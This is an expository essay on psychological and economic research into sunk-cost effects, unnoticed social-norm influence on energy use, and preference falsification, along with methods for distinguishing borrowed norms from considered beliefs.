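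People also answer differently about themselves than about a friend, but only when the question is about happiness. Zultan and his co-authors suspect social desirability bias: people may be embarrassed to admit that a pointless extra session would please them, and speak more freely about a friend. But they may also sincerely believe that their friends are pettier than they are. Friedman and his co-authors note that people often expect sunk costs to bias both themselves and others. The researchers use such predictions to study how people think minds work. A prediction about a friend may therefore reflect the respondent's beliefs about human nature more than it reflects the friend or anything the respondent is hiding.

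Under every wording, though, the longer outcome became much more popular once there was a cheaper deal to regret.

### Regret, reputation or a good rule?

Zultan's team tested regret as an explanation in a third study, with 94 people in Germany and the van scenario. Of these, 72% thought the man would prefer the longer job if he had turned down the hourly rate, compared with 35% if he hadn't had the option. Turning it down made people expect him to feel more wasteful if he finished early (4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0), but not significantly more regretful. Ratings of waste predicted people's answers, and adding ratings of regret did not improve the prediction. The test is not decisive, because the two ratings were closely related and people gave them after choosing, perhaps partly to justify their choice.

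Other evidence for regret is also weak. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated two influential experiments on regret and couldn't reproduce the main result of either. They had more success with a 1976 study in which people split money between two divisions of a company. People gave more to a division if they had picked it earlier than if another manager had. Dhanda and her co-authors attribute this to a need to justify past decisions, but people may also have given more because they presumably thought the division they picked was the better one. People also gave less to a division after bad results than after good ones, which is the opposite of throwing good money after bad.

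Concern for reputation is a better-supported explanation. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which people were more likely to persist with a task when they believed a partner could see their decisions. The researchers hadn't predicted this, so the result needs replicating. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, argues that people stick with failing plans to protect their standing and their relationships. If so, what someone does with leftovers in front of guests is a poor guide to what they would do alone.

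However, a wish to look good can't be the whole explanation. In eight experiments with 6,076 people, *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (Olivola, 2018) found that people also stick with something because of what somebody else has spent on it, even if that person will never know. *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes Olivola's example of a cousin who gives you an ugly, uncomfortable sweater. You may be more willing to wear it once you learn that she saved a month's salary to buy it. That could be out of kindness to her, or because you feel her money should not go to waste.

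People sometimes persist with something for reasons unrelated to waste. De Mattei and Michael ran four experiments with 1,481 people. In some scenarios, the effort already spent would not be lost because people could use its results for something else. Another person's effort still made people more likely to carry on, perhaps because of social expectations. For example, a guest may finish a dish that took the host all day to cook, even if the host would happily eat the leftovers tomorrow.

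Arkes and Peter Ayton proposed in 1999 that adults have learned the rule "Don't waste", which is usually good advice, and apply it even to money that is already gone. As evidence, they cited studies in which animals and young children didn't seem to make this mistake. In one, older children were less willing to buy a merry-go-round ticket after losing a ticket than after losing the same amount of cash, but the youngest children made no such distinction. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* disputes the evidence on children, citing another study in which the share of answers that correctly ignored sunk costs rose from 16% among the youngest group to 37% among adults.

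The idea of an overextended rule doesn't depend on the children, though. It would help explain why studying economics made no difference when Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to another 181 students. About a third chose Michigan whether or not they had studied it, even though one group had covered sunk costs that same semester. The rule can also be useful. The economist Richard Thaler suggested that people pay for a gym in advance because they know they will then feel obliged to go. The essay argues that people who drop a project whenever a better one appears may never finish anything, or learn what any of their projects was worth.

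Some people preferred the longer job even when there was no cheaper deal, perhaps because they wanted to make full use of what they had paid for. But that motive applies equally to both versions of the van scenario, so it can't explain why turning down the hourly rate made such a difference.

Thaler explains the blizzard example by assuming that each further loss hurts less than the one before, which doesn't require a norm against waste. Suppose that losing *x* dollars feels like −√*x*, that sitting in the snow is as bad as losing $16, and that the game is worth 4 units of pleasure. Someone with a free ticket is indifferent between going and staying at home, because 4 − √16 = 0. Someone who paid $9 gets −√9 = −3 by staying at home. If he goes, he lumps the ticket and the snow together as a loss of $25 and gets 4 − √25 = −1, so he goes. Arkes and Blumer accept that this describes the pattern,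 but they think it leaves open why a sure loss is so painful. They answer that people hate to admit waste.

### Would people really do it?

Most of this evidence comes from people imagining what they or somebody else would do, so it is itself stated-preference evidence. A norm against waste could affect these answers the way it affects answers about food. Someone who says he would finish the tent may like to think of himself as a person who doesn't let things go to waste.

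Zultan and his co-authors doubt that anyone would really book another dental appointment that they knew to be useless. People may hope the job takes longer, but to prolong it deliberately they would have to deceive themselves about the reason. That self-deception might be easier with time than with money, because time is harder to keep track of. Dilip Soman had earlier found that sunk time influences people less than sunk money. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023), Petrov, Chan and colleagues repeated his work with 821 Americans. One scenario again showed a weaker effect for time, but in another, both time and money had an effect.

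Many people say they would ignore what they have paid when faced with a hypothetical choice. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman (2025) asked roughly 500 Americans whether they would go to a game in bad weather. If they had paid $40 for the tickets, 32% said they would go, compared with 14% if friends had given them the tickets. Paying made people more likely to go, but about two-thirds would still stay at home. Asked about a tennis player with a painful elbow and a $300 club membership, 76% said they would stop playing.

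It is also unclear whether the scenarios all measure the same thing. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025) points out that any single theory of sunk costs depends on them doing so, but that researchers have rarely tested whether they do. For example, someone might finish the tent out of pride but eat the $5 dinner because throwing it away feels wrong.

Real money can reverse the sunk cost effect. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the usual bias in hypothetical scenarios. But when people invested real money in a project and then decided whether to put in more, those who had invested more at the start were less likely to continue. Negrini and his co-authors think people who had already risked a lot may have become wary of losing more. Similarly, in Koley and Reich's experiments on unused purchases, people who had wasted money on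 something then cut back on other spending. A family that regrets its €30 fish might therefore eat it anyway, as Arkes would expect, or throw it away and buy cheaper food for the rest of the week.

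## Do people know which of their values are borrowed?

If someone asked the mother why the family ate the expensive fish, she might say that good food shouldn't go in the bin. She probably wouldn't mention what her relatives would think of her. Her explanation may be right, but a neighbour who had never watched her cook could have guessed it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often explain their own behaviour this way, by repeating their culture's theory about why people do such things.

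### Saving energy because the neighbours do

In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008) tested whether people notice when a descriptive norm influences them. They first asked 810 Californians by telephone how often they tried to save energy and how important four reasons were for doing so. They also asked about related beliefs, such as how much money people could save at home and how often their neighbours tried to save energy.

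| Reason for saving energy | Average importance, from 1 to 4 | Correlation between the related belief and reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| It protects the environment | 3.41 | 0.06 |
| It benefits society | 3.17 | 0.23 |
| It saves money | 3.07 | 0.03 |
| Other people are doing it | 2.93 | 0.45 |

People rated what others did as the least important reason, yet their beliefs about their neighbours were the best predictor of their own reported effort. They did acknowledge some influence, since 3 on this scale meant "very important".

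The two columns of numbers also measure different things. The correlations concern what people believe about saving energy, and someone can believe that it protects the environment without caring much about the environment. In a statistical model that included all the answers, the importance people gave to the environment and to money did predict their effort, with standardised coefficients of 0.17 and 0.15. Beliefs about what neighbours and other Californians do had a larger coefficient, 0.26. People's own explanations therefore seem to have been informative but incomplete.

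The survey also relied on self-reported effort, and people who try hard may assume that their neighbours do too. Bell (2015) points out that such correlations can also arise when people act alike because they have the same motives. If every family on a street has a high electricity bill, they may all save energy without knowing or caring what the others do.

Nolan and her co-authors therefore ran an experiment in San Marcos, California. They randomly assigned 981 households to five groups and hung messages on their doors recommending four habits, such as using fans instead of air conditioning. One group read that 77% of local residents often used fans. Three other groups read that fans could save them up to $54 a month, prevent up to 262 pounds of greenhouse gases a month, or cut their electricity demand by 29% for the sake of future generations. The last group read only that fans save energy.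 The researchers then read the households' electricity meters to measure the effect.

In later interviews, 371 households remembered reading the messages, and 271 of those had usable meter readings. During the month of the campaign, the 46 households that had read about their neighbours averaged 12.97 kilowatt-hours a day, after adjustment for earlier use, about 8% less than the 14.17 averaged by the other groups combined. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the following month.

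Interviewers also asked people how much the messages had motivated them to save energy, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). People who had read about their neighbours saved the most energy but gave the lowest average rating, 1.76. This was significantly below the average for people who had read about the environment (2.07), but not significantly below the averages for people who had read about money (1.86) or had been given no reason (1.94).

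This doesn't necessarily mean that people are especially bad at noticing social pressure. Each household saw only one kind of message, so nobody could compare the different kinds. To notice the effect, people would have had to know how much electricity they would have used without the message, and a saving of 1.2 kilowatt-hours a day is easy to miss. Also, the person who answered the door may not have been the one who turned off the air conditioning.

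The message also may not have put anyone under pressure. If 77% of households in the same climate often use fans, fans probably keep a house cool enough. Somebody who switches to fans for that reason has learned something useful about them, and would keep using them even after hearing that the neighbours didn't mind either way, whereas a borrowed norm would disappear.

Later trials confirm that comparisons with neighbours reduce energy use, though usually by less than 8%. Opower, a company built on a related experiment by the same team, sends households reports that compare their energy use with that of similar homes nearby. *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2018) reports average savings of 2% to 5%. *The Critical Role of Second-Order Normative Beliefs in Predicting Energy Conservation* (Jachimowicz, Hauser and colleagues,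 2018) analyses 211 of the company's randomised trials, covering 16 million households in 27 American states, and finds smaller savings, from 0.81% to 2.55% depending on the state.

The effect also depends on who receives the report. Schultz and his co-authors describe an analysis in which politically conservative households with high consumption and no record of supporting environmental causes used more electricity after receiving a report, perhaps because they didn't want to resemble the people it described. In Germany, similar reports had only a small effect, and FORRT's *Social norms and energy conservation*, a record of replications, classes that result as mixed. All these trials test whether the reports change behaviour, but not whether people know why it changed, which was the more surprising half of Nolan's finding.

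### Noticing influence on other people

People detect the influence of social norms fairly readily in others, though *Secret Agents of Influence* describes it as largely undetected. For *Do People Really Think They are Alone in a Crowd of Sheep?* (2020), Plowman asked students who owned iPhones how much their friends' and classmates' phones had influenced their decision to buy one, compared with the average student at their university. On a scale where 4 meant "about the same", they rated themselves 3.56 on average. Students who answered about a close friend rated the friend 4.01.

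The gap is under half a point, but the study had 287 participants and reproduced a result first found with 40 students at Princeton. The answers about friends rule out the explanation that people judge any individual to be less conformist than a group. Plowman favours the introspection illusion, in which people judge themselves by searching their thoughts, where they find little sign of others' influence, but judge other people by what they do.

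Embarrassment about conforming may also partly explain these ratings. Some of the students first read that following one's friends is good, and they too rated themselves as less influenced than average. However, the text barely changed how desirable they thought being influenced was, so this is a weak test of the role of embarrassment.

Research on eating suggests that some people know when others influence them. In *Failure to report social influences on food intake* (2014), participants who watched a video of two people eating together recognised that one was influencing the other. In a second study, each participant watched a video of herself eating with a companion who worked for the researchers. Those who considered themselves responsive to social cues reported the companion's influence accurately, while others seemed to deny it.

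People can also report an influence that isn't there. In *Conflicting internal and external eating cues* (2017), hungry participants ate less when exposed to a norm of eating little, but said that other people's behaviour had no effect on them. Participants who had already eaten did not eat significantly more when exposed to a norm of eating a lot, yet they said that others had made them eat more. Failing to notice an influence can't explain why this second group reported one. The researchers suspect that participants had a motive to misreport, and someone who eats on a full stomach may well want an excuse. Similarly, a host might blame her guests' expectations for a huge pot of rice that she would have cooked anyway.

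### Values that people rarely question

People may know where a value came from without knowing why they hold it. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, propose that values are cultural truisms, meaning beliefs that are widely shared and rarely questioned. Hardly anyone argues for waste, for example, so people seldom have to defend the view that it is bad.

To test this, the researchers asked people to analyse their reasons for particular values and checked whether their ratings of those values changed. Suppose the mother rates thrift at 6 out of 7. If she has thought about it before, being asked for reasons should remind her of the ones that led her to 6, and her rating should stay about the same. If she hasn't, she has to come up with reasons on the spot. Those reasons may make the case for thrift seem stronger or weaker than it felt, so her rating may rise to 7 or fall to 4.

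In the first of three experiments, analysing their reasons for the values changed how people rated them. In the second, it changed the ratings only if the researchers hadn't supplied supporting reasons. Maio and Olson expected this result if people's values ordinarily lack such reasons. In the third, the effect appeared across people who differed in various personal characteristics.

But searching for reasons might instead disturb a sound judgement. The mother's dislike of waste may rest on years of experience that she can't easily put into words. Given five minutes to explain it, she might say only that bread costs money, notice that it costs very little, and lower her rating. The lower rating would then show that she is bad at explaining her value, not that she had no grounds for it.

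The second experiment seems to count against this explanation, because people who were given reasons did not change their ratings. But they may not have changed them because they didn't have to search for reasons themselves. The third experiment gives the explanation some support. People's ratings predicted their related attitudes less well after they had analysed their reasons, but only among high self-monitors, who adjust how they present themselves to suit the situation. Perhaps high self-monitors looked for reasons that would sound good to somebody else.

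The reasons people give for a value when asked may not be the ones that led them to hold it. People can even give reasons for views they never held. In "choice blindness" experiments, researchers secretly alter some of a person's answers and then ask the person to explain them. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found that when people falsely believe they held a different view and invent reasons for it, their political attitudes can change lastingly.

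Thinking of reasons for a majority's choice can also make people more likely to follow it. The psychologist Bergquist and his colleague Emma Ejelöv asked people online to choose between products, which in two of their studies differed only in the colour of the package. Some participants were told which product most others had chosen. Others were told this and also had to explain, before choosing, why most people might have picked it. They followed the majority more often. Of those who gave an explanation, 84% thought it was a good one. Similarly, someone who adopts her in-laws' rule about leftovers might find convincing reasons for it and come to regard it as her own conclusion.

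Reasons can still affect how firmly people hold their values. In *Attitudes and Values*, Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) describe an experiment in which people read and rated arguments for and against equality. An essay attacking equality then changed their views less than it otherwise would have. In another experiment, an attack on equality changed people's attitudes to affirmative action more than a direct attack on affirmative action did. We would expect this if people are used to defending their opinions on policy but not the values behind them.

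According to Hanel and his co-authors, experiments that change one value tend to move similar values in the same direction and opposing values in the other. Schwartz's model treats conformity and independence as opposing values, so a person who comes to care more about conformity should come to care less about independence. If so, someone who questions a single family rule about waste may also revise other values related to it.

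Thinking about the reasons for a value can also affect behaviour. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) had some participants think about their reasons for valuing equality and only reminded others of equality. When the researchers then put participants in meaningless groups, those who had thought about their reasons behaved in a more egalitarian way. In a second experiment, people who thought about their reasons for valuing helpfulness were more helpful than people who had rated their positive feelings about it.

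The two experiments suggest another reason why people's behaviour differs from what they say about waste, though neither experiment was about waste. A family may sincerely condemn waste and still throw out the rice because no particular reason to keep it comes to mind at that moment. If so, a poster telling people that waste is bad would do little, since they already agree, but asking them why they think so might do more. However, a family would have to remember its answer for much longer than a participant in an experiment does.

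People may follow a truism even when nobody is watching, so it is not necessarily a borrowed norm. A value may also last for decades without being a considered belief. In *Attitude Strength, Attitude Stability, and the Effects of Analyzing Reasons*, Erber, Hodges and Wilson cite a study of civil rights workers whose political attitudes changed little over 20 years. The workers presumably had to defend their views, but an unexamined attitude might last just as long if nobody challenged it.

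### Professing a value under pressure

Some people know that a value they profess isn't their own. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting your preferences in public because of perceived social pressure. It differs from giving flattering answers about yourself in a survey because other people see it and draw conclusions from it. In *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989), Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone.

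The mechanism also works at a dinner table. Suppose ten guests are full and would like to leave some food, but each is afraid of looking wasteful. Two would leave food if at least one other guest did, a third if at least two others did, a fourth if at least three did, and so on up to the tenth, who would need to see all nine others do it. Nobody will leave food first, so all ten clear their plates.

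Suppose that one of the first two guests feels slightly unwell and stops eating, whatever the others do. The other sees this and stops too. Two people stopping is enough for the third guest to stop, and so on until all ten have left food. The norm has vanished, even though nine of the guests have the same preferences as before. An observer who had taken the ten clean plates as evidence that all ten guests hate waste would be very surprised.

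As long as the guests keep finishing their food, they are in a state of pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm that they think others accept. Each guest knows that she is only going along with the norm, but mistakenly assumes that the others have thought about it and agree with it. If the guests learned what the others privately thought, they might all stop following the norm at once.

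Researchers can tell whether a group is in this state only by measuring both what people privately think and what they believe others think. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2021) measured both in a large representative sample of American adults, and measured willingness to act through a decision about donating real money. Participants underestimated both how many other Americans try to fight climate change and how many think people should.

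The Americans underestimated support for a norm that many of them accepted, whereas the guests at the dinner overestimate support for a norm they reject. Both mistakes could affect what people do about waste. A diner who hates waste might leave half her meal at a restaurant because she thinks asking for a box would look stingy, although most people around her would approve. An observer could then wrongly infer that she doesn't mind waste, just as an observer can wrongly infer that someone who finishes a meal does mind it.

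Jachimowicz and his co-authors also measured both kinds of belief by asking 2,001 people, in the states where Opower had run its trials, whether saving energy helps the environment and whether most of their neighbours believe that it does. Energy reports saved more energy in states where people thought their neighbours believed this, while people's own beliefs did not significantly predict the savings.

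That seems to suggest that the opinions people attribute to their neighbours matter more than their own. However, the survey and the trials involved different households, so the comparison is only between whole states. Beliefs about neighbours, on their own, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in savings between trials. The researchers report support from a later experiment, but its 561 participants were asked to imagine an energy bill.

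McDonald and Crandall (2015) note that the prejudices people report correspond almost perfectly to what is socially acceptable. This match doesn't show whether people are hiding their views, because they may be concealing prejudices that their group condemns or may have sincerely adopted the group's opinions.

### Can pressure reverse what people want?

A person who falsifies her preferences still knows what they are. In 2025 the blogger Benjamin Hoffman argued that coercion can go further and make people internalise the opposite of what they want, which he calls preference inversion. He suggests that when a group punishes people merely for showing a desire, they have to behave convincingly as if they didn't have it, not just deny it. They may end up condemning the desire in themselves.

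Hoffman's main example is religious communities that teach people to regard sex as bad. Some members have sex outside marriage and bitterly regret it. Hoffman thinks neither the condemnation nor the regret honestly reflects what these people want, though they appear simply to be acting against their own values. He adds that some of them find sex difficult even after they marry, when their community suddenly approves of it. He makes an exception for groups such as the Amish, whose rules he believes do support marriage.

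Hoffman's argument would also apply to waste, although he doesn't discuss it. A child whose parents punished her whenever she left food on her plate might grow up to eat until she feels ill, feel guilty whenever she leaves food, and sincerely tell an interviewer that she hates waste. If Hoffman is right, her guilt might only be evidence of how her parents treated her, although we would normally take it as evidence that she cares about thrift.

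The evidence for preference inversion is thin. Hoffman cites a low-ranking male chimpanzee that was seen hiding his erection with his hand when a dominant male appeared. But the chimpanzee presumably still wanted to mate, so he seems to have concealed his preference rather than inverted it. Hoffman also cites experiments in which men's physical arousal matched their professed identity more closely than women's did. He takes this as a sign that men learn to want what society expects of them, though men might equally choose identities that fit what already arouses them.

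When Hoffman posted the argument on a discussion forum, a reader asked for a concrete case where it would matter, such as distributing malaria nets. Hoffman replied that development programmes often count it as a success when people take up schooling and office careers, and that taking these up leads the same people to endorse the programmes. That may be a good reason to be careful with their endorsements. But people who come to value schooling after going to school may simply have learned what it is good for, and the example doesn't show that they ever wanted the opposite.

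A deeper objection is that Hoffman judges what people really want by their interests as organisms, which include reproduction, so a celibate monk counts as a likely victim of coercion. If we judge people's interests by their own standards instead, a monk who has thought hard about celibacy, and would stay celibate even if nobody minded him giving it up, isn't making a mistake.

Nobody appears to have tested preference inversion directly. Researchers can't ethically threaten people until their desires reverse, but they could follow people who leave strict communities and see whether the condemned desire returns once the threat is gone. They would need to decide in advance which result would count against the theory. Otherwise, its defenders could treat the desire's return as proof that the threat had suppressed it, and its continued absence as proof that the threat had worked.

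## How can a borrowed norm be told apart from a considered belief?

Researchers who track people after they leave a strict community can see which of their values survive the move. They can test everyday norms with smaller changes in people's circumstances and get results sooner. Suppose a brother and sister both switch off the lights when they leave a room, and both say that leaving them on is wasteful. The brother has borrowed the norm and would drop it if nobody expected it of him, while the sister has thought about it and would keep it. Researchers can look for this difference in at least six ways.

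| Test | What the researcher does | What counts against a considered belief |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Compares what people say or do in public and in private | They drop the norm in private |
| Other people's views | Changes what people believe others do or approve of | They drop the norm when others don't share it |
| Reasons | Asks people to rate their reasons for complying | They comply mainly to avoid trouble or guilt |
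| Deliberation | Gives people information and time to think | They drop the norm after thinking about it |
| Other circumstances | Asks what people would do if things were different | Their answers depend on the company and not on the facts |
| Attention | Interviews people about what they look for when they choose | They look for ways to satisfy somebody else |

### Changing the audience

A researcher can randomly assign some people to a face-to-face interview and others to an anonymous form. If fewer people endorse the norm on the form, some of those interviewed probably endorsed it to make a good impression on the interviewer.

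Ross and Wang (2025) explain in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms* that in Kuran's model of preference falsification, people weigh others' reactions to what they say against the downside of being insincere. On an anonymous form, the brother can't please his sister by condemning waste, so he has less reason to pretend.

But the respondent has to believe that the form is anonymous. Ross and Wang make the same point about elections, which can reveal hidden opinions only if voters trust that the ballot is secret. Someone who has just given a researcher their address may doubt that their answers are anonymous.

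An audience can also help people do what they already believe they should. The sister might forget to turn off the lights when she is alone but remember when her children are watching. A researcher who looked only at her behaviour would wrongly conclude that she had borrowed the norm. Comparing her answers in public and in private as well would help, because she would condemn waste in both.

The test can also miss social pressure that has already changed someone's mind. In Kuran's account, people who voice a false preference sometimes come to hold it. If the brother praises thrift at enough family dinners, he may start switching off the lights at home. The norm is then no longer borrowed, but he may still never have considered whether it makes sense.

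Ross and Wang would also question the assumption that the private answer is the real one. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat beliefs and preferences as something we attribute to people to coordinate our expectations of one another, rather than as hidden inner states. On this view, the brother's preference about the lights may depend on who is there, and he may have no secret preference for leaving them on that company forces him to suppress.

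### Changing beliefs about other people

According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people usually follow a social norm on two conditions. They expect others to follow it, and they expect others' approval for following it or disapproval for breaking it. Ross and Wang report a rough consensus among researchers that norms are conditional in this way.

To find out which condition matters, a researcher can change the two beliefs separately. The researcher tells one group that most of their neighbours leave the lights on, a second that most of their neighbours wouldn't mind if they did the same, a third both things, and a fourth neither. The brother might keep switching his lights off after hearing that his neighbours leave theirs on, but stop once he hears that they wouldn't mind if he left his on. The researcher should find a neighbourhood where both statements are true.

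If the news has no effect, people may not have believed it. Ross and Wang cite research finding that binge drinking among American students fell only gradually as students revised their beliefs about how common it was, and that those beliefs remained inaccurate. We may therefore learn little from a single leaflet about the neighbours. The leaflet may also describe the wrong people, since the brother might care about his sister's opinion but not the neighbours'. Moving house is a more thorough test, because a person who moves can come under different norms without anyone's expectations changing.

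If the news does have an effect, people may have conformed or learned something. *conditional meta preferences* describes an imagined person whose belief is clearly borrowed, since they would want to keep it despite strong evidence against it but would want to drop it if most of their social group did. Most people probably respond to both evidence and their social group, which makes the results hard to interpret.

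### An example with invented figures

Suppose a researcher randomly divides 1,500 people into three equal groups and asks them whether leaving the lights on in an empty room is wasteful. All the figures here are invented.

| How people answer | What they learn first | Say it is wasteful |
|---|---|---|
| To an interviewer | Nothing | 80% |
| Anonymously | Nothing | 65% |
| Anonymously | Most of their neighbours don't mind | 45% |

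The first two groups differ only in their audience, so the audience effect is 80 − 65 = 15 percentage points. The last two differ only in what they know about their neighbours, so the norm effect is 65 − 45 = 20 points. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence intervals are about 9 to 21 points for the audience effect and 14 to 26 for the norm effect.

Both effects are net changes. If the interviewer's presence led 18 people in 100 to say yes instead of no, and three to say no instead of yes, the audience effect would still be 15 points. The researcher also can't tell which people would have answered differently under other conditions, because each person answered only once.

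The split between the two effects also depends on the order in which the researcher makes the changes. Suppose a fourth group learns that the neighbours don't mind and then answers an interviewer, and 70% say yes. The norm effect is then only 10 points in front of an interviewer (80 − 70), and the audience effect is 25 points among people who know about their neighbours (70 − 45). The total is 35 points either way. Without the fourth group, the researcher could conclude that the neighbours matter more than the audience, even though the evidence is mixed.

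It is tempting to call the 20 points conformity, but they may be reasonable learning. Suppose a woman isn't sure whether lights use enough electricity to matter, and thinks there is a 60% chance that they do. She also thinks that if they do matter, there is only a 20% chance that most neighbours wouldn't mind, and that if they don't matter, there is a 60% chance. When she learns that most neighbours don't mind, she should revise her estimate to

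(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.12 / 0.36,

or about 33%. If she calls something wasteful only when she thinks it probably matters, her answer changes from yes to no, even if she doesn't care at all about fitting in.

One way to separate learning from conformity is to tell everybody beforehand how much electricity a bulb uses. The neighbours' opinion then adds less information, but it is just as useful for fitting in. If the news about the neighbours then lowered the share who say yes by only 5 points instead of the original 20, most of the original drop probably came from learning. This isn't conclusive, because people who feel well informed may also become more willing to disagree with their neighbours.

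The 45% who still say yes are equally hard to classify. Some will have thought about the question, but others may have heard "turn that light off" so often as children that a lit empty room makes them feel guilty. The researcher tested the answers by removing the interviewer and changing respondents' beliefs about their neighbours, but this guilt depends on neither. A father who clears his plate out of habit when he eats alone would probably pass both tests too.

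The share of people with considered beliefs about lights could also be higher than 45%, because some of the 55% who say no may have thought hard and concluded that modern bulbs use too little electricity to worry about.

### Asking people why they comply

Researchers can ask people whether they act out of guilt. In 1989 the psychologists Richard Ryan and James Connell published a scale for this, developed with schoolchildren, that covers four kinds of reason, from external pressure to enjoyment. For switching off lights, the reasons might be "because my family would complain", "because I'd feel guilty if I didn't", "because I think saving energy is important" and "because I enjoy it". Somebody who gives only the first reason has probably borrowed the norm, while somebody who stresses the third at least endorses it.

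Guilt is ambiguous evidence of whether a norm is borrowed or considered. A person may feel guilty because a parent used to shout at them, or because they have failed to do something they believe in on reflection. Most people feel guilty when they break a promise, but we wouldn't conclude that they had borrowed the idea that promises matter.

Researchers often combine the ratings into one score:

score = 2 × enjoyment + importance − guilt − 2 × external pressure.

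The combined score can hide the people who matter most here. Suppose the sister rates importance and guilt at 4 out of 4 and the other two reasons at 1. Her score is 2 + 4 − 4 − 2 = 0. A man who barely cares about lights and rates all four reasons at 1 also scores 0, so it is better to look at the four ratings separately.

The method also assumes that people know their reasons. The case of the Californians who saved energy when they read about their neighbours suggests that people often overlook social influence, but people may know more about other influences. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* reports that people were often highly accurate about how they had made value-based choices. They were more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted, and more accurate than informed observers, though accuracy varied a lot between people. A person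 who can say how much she cared about a lamp's price and brightness may still not notice that she wanted it because her friends had one.

### Information and time to think

By definition, a considered belief survives informed reflection, so the most direct test is to let people reflect. A researcher could ask people whether leaving lights on is wasteful, give a random half of them facts and arguments on both sides, and ask everyone again a week later. If someone who received the facts and arguments still says anonymously that it is wasteful, that is fairly good evidence of a considered belief.

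However, the choice of facts can steer the result. A 10-watt bulb that burns for five hours uses 0.05 kilowatt-hours, which costs 1.5 cents at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. If 30 million households each leave one on that long every evening, they use 1.5 million kilowatt-hours a night. Both facts are true, but people who read only about the 1.5 cents will probably worry less about the lights than people who read only about the 1.5 million kilowatt-hours.

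People deliberating in a group may also adjust what they say to suit the other members. Deliberating alone avoids this, but people who have always taken it for granted that thrift is good may abandon that belief only because they can't think of a good argument for it within the week.

People also judge their own second thoughts differently from other people's. *Self-other differences in the perceived authenticity of attitudes expressed toward social groups* found that people regarded their own slow, controlled responses about social groups as more authentic than their automatic ones, but judged other people's fast and slow responses equally authentic. The slow responses tended to be kinder, so people may have preferred them because they fit a flattering self-image. Someone who condemns waste only after thinking about it might call that her real opinion for the same reason. Even if it is her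 real opinion, that does not settle whether it should override what she does.

### Asking about different circumstances

A claim about what somebody values should predict what they would do in circumstances very different from the present ones, including when they have different information or expect others to behave differently. A researcher can therefore describe several situations and look at the pattern of answers. The brother, the sister and a father who switches off the lights out of habit might behave as follows if they had never discussed the reasons with one another.

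| If... | Brother (borrowed norm) | Sister (considered belief) | Father (habit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| he or she lived alone | Leaves lights on | Switches them off | Switches them off |
| nobody they knew minded | Leaves lights on | Switches them off | Switches them off |
| electricity became free and perfectly clean | Switches them off while the family expects it | Leaves lights on | Switches them off |

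The father is the most consistent of the three, but he has thought about it least. The sister switches off the lights to save money and reduce pollution, so she has no reason to do it when electricity is free and clean. A considered belief can change when the relevant facts change, so it would be a mistake to look for values that never change.

Considered beliefs can depend on different facts, though. Another woman might conclude after careful thought that carelessness with anything useful is a bad habit, and would switch off the lights even if electricity were free. A researcher who didn't know her reason might mistake her belief for a borrowed norm like the father's. So it makes sense to ask people for their reasons before choosing which circumstances to ask about.

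An advantage of this test is that many of the circumstances actually occur, such as moving out of a parent's home or installing solar panels, whereas nobody can observe what a person would think with perfect information and no social pressure. A researcher can ask people beforehand what they will do and check a year later. People who buy solar panels may care more about energy than most, so following the same people over time is better than comparing them with their neighbours.

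The check is necessary because people can be wrong about what they would want. *preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the example of someone who wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but falsely believes he will want apples again. Similarly, the brother may sincerely predict that he would switch off the lights if he lived alone, then move into his own flat and find that he doesn't bother. The essay recommends assessing preferences over time rather than at a single moment.

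### Asking what people look for

All the tests so far are meant to show why a person follows a given rule about waste. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, starts earlier, with how people come to consider the options they choose from. Someone who makes a witty remark at work chose it over other remarks, but had already decided to look for witty things to say. Edelman calls this earlier decision an attentional policy, and thinks it reveals more about the person than the remark does.

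An interviewer can ask which situations a person is often in and what she pays attention to in each. A woman who says she looks for ways to use things up when she cooks should be able to describe options she considered recently, such as making soup from limp carrots or freezing half a loaf, including some she rejected. She should also know when the policy doesn't apply, perhaps when she is cooking for a sick child. Somebody who only wants to sound thrifty would probably find these questions harder.

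Edelman then asks why the person adopted the policy. Some policies are instrumental, meaning people adopt them to bring about a particular result. In one of his examples, a man speaks carefully at work because his boss fires people who don't. Others are constitutive, meaning people see them as part of something they care about, as honesty may be part of a good friendship. Edelman counts only constitutive policies as values.

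The interviewer looks for signs that a policy is instrumental. The person gives a few reasons that all point to one result, and she keeps checking whether the policy is working. She would happily drop it if the result were guaranteed, and would let a clone or a machine take over. For example, someone who speaks carefully around her boss would relax if the boss left. When a policy is constitutive, the person has more varied reasons for it, gives it her full attention, and wants to do the thing herself, so an honest friend wouldn't send a clone to have her conversations.

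The same questions can help interpret a particular choice. Edelman imagines Janet, who believes in taking responsibility for her family and takes a soul-crushing job because it is the only way to feed her children. If she considered many ways of taking responsibility, the choice expresses that value. If she was looking for any job that paid, the choice mainly reflects a bad situation, and Edelman would not treat it as a preference for the job. A family that buys only special offers because it is short of money may be in a similar position.

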